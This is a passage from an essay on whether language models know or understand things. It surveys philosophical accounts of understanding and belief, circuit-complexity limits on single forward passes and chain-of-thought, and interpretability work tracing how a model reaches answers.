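Catherine Elgin, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, gives a more demanding definition. To understand a topic, a person has to endorse on reflection a connected network of commitments about it. The network must rest on fact, respond to evidence, and support nontrivial inferences and arguments. Most of these conditions concern how the commitments fit together and what one can do with them, and a model could in principle meet them in one pass. Endorsement on reflection is different because it suggests stepping back to examine the network.

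Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can come to understand something by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader with dyslexia who reads an error-filled history of the Comanche and happens to misread every error as a truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader could come to understand Comanche history this way. Others, including Grimm (2006) in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, find this implausible because they think understanding should not depend on such a large coincidence. Language models learn from text that contains many errors, but luck probably plays a much smaller part in what they get right. Inaccurate sources tend to make different errors, while accurate ones agree, so a model that learns what its sources have in common will often learn what is true.

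### The look-up table and the equation

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues use a simple example to sort out what people mean when they say a machine understands something. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements for certain times and returns the matching one. EQUATION ignores air resistance and calculates the distance as half of *g* times the square of the time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. On a test that suits LOOK-UP's stored entries, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%.

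An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because understanding consists of performance. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION, because it contains the relationship between time and distance. Chen and colleagues call Dr Decode's view model-based and Dr Benchmark's ability-based. They don't choose between them, but they think either kind of theory should be able to explain what is wrong with LOOK-UP. Someone with a model-based theory can point out that LOOK-UP lacks the relationship, and someone with an ability-based theory can test both programs on a time that is not in the table, which EQUATION can answer and LOOK-UP can't.

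Both approaches have weaknesses. A structure inside a system is little evidence of understanding if the system doesn't use it. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they keep misapplying it, even if a scan showed that their brain encodes the law. Good performance, meanwhile, doesn't show how far an ability extends. If all we know about EQUATION is that it predicts well in a vacuum, we can't say whether it understands falling objects or only falling objects in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues raise the same doubt about GPT-4's top-10% score on the American bar exam. For a law student, such a score suggests a wider ability and some relevant experience, but for a language model it may not.

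Some philosophers add requirements to one approach or the other, such as felt experience or a suitable causal history. For example, an image classifier that outputs only "class 949" is arguably classifying strawberries because people took and labelled photographs of strawberries, not because of anything in its code. Whether text alone can provide such a history is the question of grounding.

Chen and colleagues also insist on specifying which system is supposed to understand. They distinguish a trained model on its own from the same model with access to further resources, and compare this to asking whether graduates of a certain institute understand logic with the help of pencil and paper. The distinction matters for reasoning models because "a single pass doesn't understand long division" and "a reasoning model does" are claims about different systems. The first is about one run through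 the layers, and the second is about thousands of runs and the text they produce. Both could be true of the same set of weights, just as a person may be unable to do long division in her head but able to do it on paper.

### Can an approximation be knowledge?

Suppose a woman looks at a hall with 90 people in it. She doesn't know that there are 90, but she knows that there are more than 50 and fewer than 200, and probably that there are about 90. Williamson explains cases like this by margins for error in his 1992 paper *Inexact Knowledge*. If she can judge the number by eye to within ten people, the most she can know is that there are between 80 and 100. She can't know that there are at least 85, because for all she can tell there might be 82.

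It follows that she doesn't know that she knows there are at least 80. As far as she can tell, there might be only 81. In that case the most she could know would be that there are between 71 and 91, so she wouldn't know that there are at least 80. Williamson (2014) argues from models of this kind that a person can know something even when their own evidence makes it very improbable that they know it. If he is right, a language model's inability to tell which of its answers it knows wouldn't show that it knows none of them.

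Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that Williamson's argument for margins of error fails when the quantity could not easily have been different. A rough estimate of 38 × 27 seems to be such a case, since the product is always 1,026. But Mahtani is disputing Williamson's explanation of inexact knowledge, and she accepts that people have such knowledge.

So the premise that an approximation cannot be knowledge is false as it stands. A model that answers that 38 × 27 is about 1,000 may well know that. If it answers 1,036, it doesn't know the product, because that answer is false, though close. The error comes from claiming more precision than the method provides, which tests often force people and models to do. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes someone who can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60% and 70% full. If she may only answer yes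 or no when asked whether the glass is pretty full, her answer conveys less than she knows. A benchmark that accepts only the exact product likewise gives no credit for knowing roughly how large it is.

DeVilling describes the opposite failure. A model might answer 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% in each and get 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as plain fact, its users will believe 15 falsehoods. They would be better off if its wording reflected its confidence.

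Elgin goes further and argues that false statements can contribute to understanding. A review of her book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers, who may treat each planet as a point with mass but no size when they calculate its motion. Nobody thinks they therefore have no understanding of the solar system. Elgin's *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023) concludes that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs, since science relies on idealisations and distortions throughout. She has even suggested that an omniscient God who wanted to understand the patterns in fluid dynamics would do well to use idealised models.

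Other philosophers think the understanding comes entirely from what is true in an idealisation. Michael Strevens holds that an idealisation draws attention to what makes a difference by leaving out what doesn't. The ideal gas law, for instance, sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero because they hardly affect how pressure and volume are related. Both sides accept that a scientist can understand gases using the ideal gas law, so both would reject the inference from "this method is only nearly right" to "nothing here is understood". EQUATION, for example, scores lower than LOOK-UP because it idealises, but most people would still say that it captures more about falling objects.

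People can use a convenient falsehood without knowing where it fails. Someone who converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by doubling and adding 30 may not know that the rule is far off at 100 degrees Celsius, where it gives 230 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 212. A physicist who ignores air resistance, by contrast, knows that this is reasonable for a hammer but not for a feather. Testing a language model on cases where its heuristic fails is a good way to find out whether it has more than the heuristic.

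### Knowing without deliberating

People recognise their friends' faces immediately. They hear at once that "the cat sat mat on the" is wrong, often without being able to name the rule, and they know that 7 + 8 is 15 without working it out. These answers count as knowledge without any further thought. If quick, automatic processes can give people knowledge, then the speed of a forward pass doesn't rule out knowledge in a model.

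The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the best reason to resist this. In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he argued that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in a space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says" (quoted in John McDowell's *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*), rather than simply describing it. A thermometer reliably shows the temperature, and a parrot might reliably squawk "red" at red things, but for Sellars neither knows anything, because neither can give or defend a reason.

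This is a serious objection to reliabilism, and if it succeeds, the chicken-sexer may not have knowledge. But it doesn't support the claim that knowledge needs deliberation. Sellars requires the ability to justify an answer, and a person who says "15" at once has that ability, since she can count it out on her fingers if someone challenges her. A model could likewise give an answer directly and defend it over the next few hundred tokens. The defence might not describe how the model got its answer, but people's justifications often don't describe how they got theirs either.

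The demand for reasons is harder to avoid for understanding than for knowledge. Linda Zagzebski finds it acceptable to say that the chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male. It sounds much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain any of it or say how one part of it led to another. Grimm, though, thinks that people can also understand something without being able to put it into words. A mechanic who can fix any engine but is very bad at explaining what she did seems to support his view.

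### Do language models have beliefs?

If knowledge requires belief, a model without beliefs knows nothing, however accurate its answers. DeVilling says that language models have no beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether a model has beliefs into two parts. To believe that it is raining, a system needs an internal state that represents the rain and a tendency to act on that state. A person who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, for example, will take an umbrella.

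Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions for representation from the main philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. A system's internal states have to carry information about the world and influence what the system does. They should take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, and their structure should mirror the structure of what they represent. Finally, they should come from some process of selection, as evolved traits do. Goldstein and Levinstein think training qualifies, since it keeps the changes that improve a model's performance.

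One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The researchers then built probes, small separate programs that try to read a given property from a model's internal activity. Using these probes, they could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. This meets the condition about information, but carrying information isn't enough for belief, since smoke carries information about fire and has no beliefs. So it also matters whether the model's moves depend on its internal representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments which indicate that models' outputs do depend on their internal states.

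They are less sure about action. A chatbot acts mostly by producing text, and its outputs would have to be stable enough that the best explanation is that it is pursuing goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave the question open. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a theory of understanding could replace belief with other internal representations.

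The most common objection is that a model's answers shift with the wording. If a model accepts a statement, rejects a paraphrase of it, and then drops its answer because the user showed disapproval, it is hard to say what it believed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tries to measure how firmly models hold individual statements. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its view about Oslo is more fragile.

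They first trained probes to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then paired each statement *P* that the model treats as true with every other statement *x* that it does not reject, and used a probe on "Given *x*, *P*" to estimate how probable *P* remains. The stability of *P* is the proportion of cases in which this probability stays above the model's threshold for belief. For example, if there are 1,000 other statements that the model doesn't reject, and *P* stays above the threshold with 880 of them, *P* scores 0.88. Across 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025, statements about where cities are typically scored 0.88, word definitions 0.74, and statements about what drugs treat 0.71.

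Dies and colleagues then paired statements that a model supported equally but with different stability, and had a simulated user object to each statement three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable statement moved more on average. The effect was often small. It was clearly different from zero in the expected direction in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and clearly in the opposite direction in one.

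These results are evidence against the idea that a model's answers simply follow the wording of the question. Some statements hold up better than others when challenged, and the difference is partly visible inside the model beforehand. The experiment assumes from the start that whatever the probe reads as "true" is a belief, so it doesn't prove that these states are beliefs. The probe's readings obeyed the relevant laws of probability exactly for fewer than one in 400 pairs of statements, though the typical correction needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. People's beliefs break those laws too, and people give different answers when survey questions are reworded, but we normally conclude that they hold some views loosely, not that they have no views. Stability isn't always good either, because, as Dies and colleagues point out, a mistake that survives all the evidence against it is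 perfectly stable.

### Understanding without felt experience

Some people would object that there is nobody inside a language model to do the understanding. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, answers with the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. Access consciousness is information being available to many parts of a mind at once, which an outside observer can describe completely. Masley argues that most human understanding depends on neither kind, and that the rest depends only on access consciousness, which current models can reproduce. He doesn't claim that the models feel anything.

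Masley thinks people resist this because they picture the mind as a single package, with an inner observer who has to be present for any thinking to happen. But a word for one ability can stop implying the others that used to accompany it. Only people and animals used to lift things, and nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. In his view, a word like "understand" misleads only if it suggests abilities that a model doesn't have, and refusing to use it misleads if the model does have them.

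Work on human understanding gives him some support. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists have a strong feeling of understanding without the understanding itself, as do people who are sure they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it.

The opposing view is more persuasive for some subjects than for others. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues, who give this example, say that being able to imagine the difference might deepen her understanding, or give her a kind that a being without consciousness could never have. John Searle's Chinese room draws on a similar intuition about language. The philosopher Stephen Turner describes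 a mother telling her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word correctly but lacks the experience that goes with it.

Even here, Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may only be how people come to understand love, not part of the understanding itself. Either way, the examples concern love, grief and the sense of enormous scale. Experience seems to contribute much less to understanding why a chess move loses, or why a number ending in 5 is divisible by 5. So someone who thinks no machine could understand grief has no particular reason to think the same about arithmetic.

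### What would count as evidence

These theories disagree about what knowledge and understanding are, but they agree on much of what would count as evidence of them. Most of that evidence falls under four criteria: accuracy, generalisation to new cases, an internal structure that matches that of the subject, and the ability to explain and correct oneself.

Accuracy means giving right answers across a subject, no more precisely than the method supports. A simple reliabilist would say accuracy is enough for knowledge, though LOOK-UP shows how little accuracy may involve. Accuracy on a particular test also becomes a poorer guide to what a model knows or understands once developers train models to do well on that test.

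A model generalises if it handles cases its training did not include, such as a falling time missing from the table or an engine with an unfamiliar design. It fails to generalise if changing the names or numbers in a problem leads to mistakes, or if it applies a rule of thumb where the rule no longer holds.

Dr Decode's criterion is internal structure. Something inside the model has to correspond to the parts of the subject and their relationships, and the model has to use it. (Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz have proposed grading such structure in tiers.) Othello-GPT does well on this criterion. Chen and colleagues contrast it with a model that other researchers trained on taxi journeys. The taxi model predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Keyon Vafa, who led the taxi research, looks for consistent world models as a sign of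 understanding. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that the world models of language models at the time fell short.

The criterion that a model can explain and correct itself comes from Sellars and Elgin. A model meets it if it can explain why an answer is right and what would make it wrong, and can find its own mistakes. It fails if it gives up a correct answer as soon as someone objects. The model that invented the time in Tokyo accepted a valid correction, but the user had to supply it.

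Researchers can test a direct answer for accuracy and generalisation, and can look for structure in the pass that produced it. But an explanation takes many tokens and therefore many passes, so a single pass could not produce one, whatever it had computed. A person who knows that 7 + 8 is 15 also needs more than an instant to say why.

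## What can one pass not compute, and what do further passes make possible?

Many questions need only a one-word or one-number answer, which a single pass might be able to compute, but computer scientists have proved limits on when it can. The proofs come from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuit complexity a better guide to transformers than the older classification of grammars and automata, because a transformer processes its whole input in a fixed number of parallel stages, while an automaton reads one symbol at a time.

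### Circuits of fixed depth

A circuit here is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate receives bits, which are zeros and ones, and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to how long the circuit takes, and size corresponds to how much hardware it needs.

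A circuit handles inputs of only one length. A method that works for every length *n* therefore corresponds to a family of circuits, one per length, and theorists study how their size and depth grow with *n*. They usually let the size grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². They also require that one simple program can produce every circuit in the family. Without this condition, called uniformity, someone could wire the answers to unsolvable problems into the circuits, one length at a time.

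If the depth stays the same for all lengths and the gates are AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs each, the problem belongs to the class AC0. TC0 adds the majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With majority gates, a circuit can check whether at least *k* of its inputs are 1, for any *k*, and so it can count. For example, to decide whether the number of ones among five bits is odd, one gate checks for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on up to five. There are exactly three ones if there are at least three but not at least four. The circuit checks for exactly one, exactly three and exactly five in parallel, and an OR gate combines the results. For 5,000 bits it needs thousands more gates but no more levels. Theorists proved in the 1980s that no circuit family of fixed depth and polynomial size can do this without majority gates.

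In the class NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*. The class P contains every problem that an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and everything in NC1 is in P.

### From layers to gates

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers directly, where solving a problem means giving the right answer to every input of every length. They assume that each value in the transformer has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That many bits can record a position in the text or an average over all positions, but they are too few to pack the whole input into one vector.

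Actual models use the same number of bits however long the text is, which is a stricter limit once the text is long enough. In one common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about one 17-millionth, so an attention head that spread its weight evenly over 100 million tokens would round every weight to zero. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with a fixed number of bits can compute only functions in AC0 when they answer directly. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, showed that the TC0 limit holds even at precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

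Merrill and Sabharwal's proof turns each layer into a few levels of gates. A function of 2 log₂ *n* bits has only *n*² possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a complete table of its values. This takes three levels, with NOT gates first, then an AND gate to recognise each possible input, then OR gates to read off the result. Majority gates can add up *n* short numbers in a fixed number of levels, *D*. To imitate attention, the circuit scores one position against all the others (three levels), adds up the scores (*D* levels), multiplies each position's vector by its share of the total (three levels), and adds up the results (*D* levels). The feed-forward step takes another three. That makes 9 + 2*D* levels per layer, plus three at the beginning to turn tokens into vectors, so a transformer with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + *L*(9 + 2*D*), which does not depend on *n*.

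The tables in this proof cover only elementary operations on short numbers, and one could describe the arithmetic in any processor the same way. So they don't make a transformer a look-up table like the one that stored falling times. A table for the whole input would need 2ⁿ rows for *n* bits, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to store.

Transformers process all positions of a text at once. This parallelism made them successful because it lets developers train them on enormous amounts of writing, but it also limits what they can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture this parallel will have a similar limit.

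### Tracking five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone shuffles them *n* times. Given the list of shuffles, a model has to output the final order. Suppose the first shuffle swaps the two leftmost cups and the second moves the leftmost cup to the far right. The order becomes B A C D E and then A C D E B. The same two shuffles in the opposite order would produce C B D E A.

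So counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough. It would be enough if every shuffle only moved the whole row along by some number of places, with cups that drop off one end returning at the other. A model could then add up the places and take the remainder after dividing by five, which TC0 circuits can do for any number of shuffles.

The obvious method follows the cups one shuffle at a time, which takes *n* sequential steps. A faster method combines the shuffles first. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so there are 120 different shuffles (counting the one that changes nothing), and any two in a row have the same effect as a single one of the 120. A table with 14,400 entries can list the result for every pair. A circuit can therefore replace shuffles 1 and 2 with one shuffle, 3 and 4 with another, and so on, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs the same way. Ten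 rounds reduce 1,024 shuffles to one, and 20 rounds are enough for just over a million. The circuit's depth grows with the logarithm of *n*, which puts the problem in NC1.

In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that a very simple conversion turns any other problem in NC1 into a question about shuffled cups. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem in its general form, for five or more objects. If circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size could track the cups for every *n*, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, in which case no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles and answer directly.

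Five is the smallest number of cups for which this argument works. The shuffles of four cups break down into stages within which order doesn't matter, so counting is enough at each stage. The full set of shuffles of five cups doesn't break down this way.

The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the order after each shuffle. It writes B A C D E after the first shuffle and A C D E B after the second. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one more shuffle, so the thousandth line takes as little work as the first. For 1,000 shuffles, the model writes 5,000 letters.

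Problems of this kind are common. Huang and colleagues mention following characters through a story, working out a chess position from a list of moves, and predicting what code will do. In each case, a model has to determine the current state of something after a long series of changes.

### What depends on a conjecture

Nobody seems to have proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, although the question has been open for decades. AI systems settled several famous problems in theoretical computer science in 2026, but this does not appear to be one of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, gives 40 groups of results in the field that OpenAI had released by 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of the titles concerns TC0 and NC1.

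The closest result on the list is about depth-three circuits without majority gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) says it broke a four-decade barrier, and proves stronger bounds. All of these bounds are for AC0, and such proofs are much harder for circuits with majority gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that theorists lack strong bounds even for majority-type circuits of depth three. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC0 could still, in principle, contain all of P.

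In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. To calculate the permanent, one chooses a number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof doesn't yield the corresponding result for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which may be more powerful. So it doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

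In 1999 Eric Allender proved, without relying on any conjecture, that TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent under a strict version of the uniformity condition. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers fall within this strict version of TC0. So no transformer can compute permanents of every size in a direct answer. But permanents are so hard to compute that a chain of thought of any practical length probably wouldn't be enough either.

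In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved an unconditional limit that a chain of thought does overcome. The task is to apply several functions, each to the result of the one before, as in a treasure hunt where every clue gives the location of the next. A masked transformer with *L* layers can't do this for *L* functions unless the length of its vectors grows as some power of *n*. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and they also proved an exponential advantage for models that can write intermediate steps. The mask matters because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, a limit of this kind for unmasked transformers would imply new limits on circuits of fixed depth, which would itself be a breakthrough.

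Writing therefore gives a proven advantage to masked models whose vectors are short compared with their input. For the five cups, the proof of an advantage still depends on the conjecture.

### How long the chain has to be

The benefit of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input. Most of the results in the following table come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The middle column gives the number of tokens in the chain for an input of 1,000 tokens, if the chain's length exactly matches the formula.

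| Length of the chain | Tokens for an input of 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| log₂ *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| *n* | 1,000 | The five cups, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can track |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000 to that power | Exactly the problems in P |
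| No limit | No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A chain of log₂ *n* tokens, or about ten for an input of 1,000, adds nothing because a circuit can check every possible chain at the same time. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only *n* possible chains. For each one, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have produced at that point. Only one chain passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. This takes more gates, but only a fixed number of extra levels. A larger vocabulary raises the number of chains to a higher power of *n*, which is still polynomial. With *n* tokens there are at least 2ⁿ possible chains, which is too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check this way.

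Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a somewhat weaker limit for these short chains, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give the tighter one. A short note may still help a real model use a method that its layers could have carried out without it, but it can't let a fixed-depth transformer compute anything outside TC0.

The easier half of the result about P is that a transformer with a chain of polynomial length can't solve any problem outside P, because each forward pass takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of passes still takes polynomial time. For the harder half, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that follows a fixed list of rules to read a cell, write a new symbol, and move one cell left or right. For each step of the machine, the transformer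 writes one token that records the new symbol, the direction of the move and the machine's internal state.

The tape isn't stored, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is under the head from the earlier steps. The sum of all the moves so far gives the head's position, and the symbol is the one written the last time the head was there. However, attention computes averages, not sums, so the same position 3 comes out as 3/8 after eight steps and 3/12 after twelve. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the transformer keep a second number, 1/8 or 1/12, next to the first. The pairs (3/8, 1/8) and (3/12, 1/12) both point in the same direction as (3, 1), so they become identical when rescaled to the same length. Transformers already contain a normalisation step that does this kind of rescaling, although the proof needs a slightly more flexible version of it and an idealised form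 of attention.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, used circuits instead of Turing machines. As Yuan and colleagues summarise their result, a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens. The circuit can have any depth, because the model can evaluate the gates one at a time and write down each value. Li and colleagues also tested their theory on four arithmetic problems. On the three that were inherently serial, the transformers succeeded only with a chain of thought.

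The original proofs of the result in the last line of the table needed a transformer whose numbers or vectors grew with the input, so a longer problem would require a larger model. Li and Wang (2025) removed this requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They treat the context window, the stretch of recent text that a model can read, as a queue. The model reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the end. A model of fixed size can run any program this way, and the window only has to be about as long as the memory the program uses. A program that takes a billion steps but needs only 1,000 memory cells would fit into a window of a few thousand tokens. The chain of thought might run to a trillion tokens, though, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

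### Exact answers at fixed depth

TC0 contains a lot of exact calculation, so these theorems don't support the assumption that a process with a fixed amount of computation can only match patterns. The argument that a single pass is a gut reaction depends on that assumption.

At school, people learn to add numbers like 58,467 and 41,538 from right to left. The last column gives 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. The next column adds up to 9, and the carry makes it 10, which produces another carry, and so on through all five columns. But a direct test can find each carry without waiting for the previous one. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. A circuit can apply this test to all columns at once, and then add each column's digits and its carry. It needs no more levels for numbers with 5,000 digits than for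 these two.

Circuits of fixed depth can add whole numbers without majority gates. With majority gates, they can also multiply and divide whole numbers and sort lists, as Huang and colleagues note. The theorem about TC0 is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a transformer can solve every problem in TC0. But Li and colleagues showed that transformers can solve all of them if their vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can carry out any TC0 circuit described in its prompt.

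Yuan and colleagues disagree. They write that transformers of fixed depth can't compute multi-digit addition, and they think the problem is exactness. A neural network is a continuous function, so its output changes gradually, while the correct answer to a sum can jump. Changing one digit of 41,538 can change every digit of the result. In their view, a smooth function will make errors near such jumps, and these will multiply with each carry.

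The first of these claims conflicts with the carry test. The second overlooks that whole numbers never fall in the middle of a jump, so a function can rise smoothly between 9 and 10 and still be exactly right at both. Small errors needn't matter either. If the software always picks the most probable token, a digit with a probability of 97% comes out the same as one with 99%. Errors build up from column to column only if the model passes carries along one at a time. Yuan and colleagues have a better case about training. They cite experiments in which transformers failed on longer sums than they had practised, or seemed to match new sums to similar ones they had seen. Those failures to learn an exact method don't show that the layers can't perform one.

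The theorems therefore limit how many steps a pass can perform in sequence, but not whether it performs them exactly. They also undermine the claim that reasoning models escape this limit by doing a different kind of computation. When a model imitates a Turing machine, each pass only finds the current symbol, looks up a rule and writes a token. No single pass goes beyond TC0, yet together the passes can solve every problem in P. This works only if every pass is exact, because one wrong symbol could spoil the rest of the computation. If passes were only guesses, a longer chain would mainly give the model more chances to make mistakes.

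### Inputs of realistic length

The TC0 results all describe what happens as *n* grows without bound, so they don't rule out any computation on inputs up to a fixed maximum length. The pairing method can track the five cups through a million shuffles in 20 rounds, so even if each round took four layers, an 80-layer model would have enough depth. If a model that answers directly loses track after a dozen shuffles, these results can't explain the failure.

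In a 2025 paper that Li and Wang describe, Merrill and Sabharwal considered transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. These can solve the cups problem without any chain of thought, and can also determine whether two points in a network are connected. A model of fixed depth needs a chain of thought at least proportional to *n*. To handle twice as many shuffles, the deeper model needs a few more layers, or a few more rounds through the same layers if it is a looped model, while the fixed-depth model needs twice as many tokens.

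Other problems probably have no such shortcut. One example is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a few known facts and 1,000 rules of the form "if A and B are true, then C is true". Each rule may need the results of two others, which need the results of still others, so nobody knows how to combine rules in pairs as one can combine shuffles. This problem, called Horn satisfiability, is complete for P, and most theorists think the depth it requires grows much faster than a logarithm. For such problems, 80 layers could be too few at lengths people use, and writing down each conclusion would make a real difference.

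### From possible to learned

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Huang and colleagues studied how training works for a single-layer transformer on problems like the cups, in which a state goes through a series of changes. The model wrote down the state after each change. They proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors, leads this model to a correct solution for short problems, including the kind that is complete for NC1.

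How far the solution extends to longer problems depends on the kind of change. If the changes are rotations, exactly one of them leads from any given state to any other, so a model trained on short series of rotations can handle much longer ones. But if the model has to follow one of five cups through arbitrary shuffles, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move a cup from, say, the third place to the fifth. Huang and colleagues found that this ambiguity prevents attention from concentrating on the relevant entries in the text. As the list gets longer, the irrelevant entries take up more of the attention, and the model can solve problems only up to a constant factor longer than its training examples.

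A further round of training can extend this range. The model writes out solutions to problems twice as long as the ones it last trained on, then trains on those solutions. Huang and colleagues proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum in their setting, so ten rounds would take it from five shuffles to 5,120. Their experiments, with rotations of six states and shuffles of five, agreed with the theory. But they analysed only models that write down every intermediate state, so their result doesn't show whether models also learn to use the pairing method, or another parallel method, inside a single pass.

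## How does a model reach an answer within one pass?

Theorems about circuits show which methods a model's layers could carry out, but not which ones the model learned in training. Nobody writes those methods by hand, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes them as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". To identify them, researchers have to examine what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

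### Tracing a single pass

The feed-forward step in each layer contains neurons, the numbers it computes between its two matrices. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Circuit Tracing* by training a substitute for the feed-forward steps. The substitute consists of features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept, and only about a hundred are active at each token.

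For any prompt, the researchers can then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the score of each possible next token. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as lines. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so they keep only the most influential part of the graph. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and manually group those with related meanings.

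In a test on a small 18-layer model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, although the test left out the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original's exactly. But nobody can interpret these terms, and two systems can produce the same output by different methods. The graphs also copy the attention weights from the original model, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

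Researchers check the graph with intervention experiments, in which they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The examples therefore show that the model can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

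### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Austin" when prompted to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, a word that does not appear in the prompt, and these combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The other is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a stored association between the two cities.

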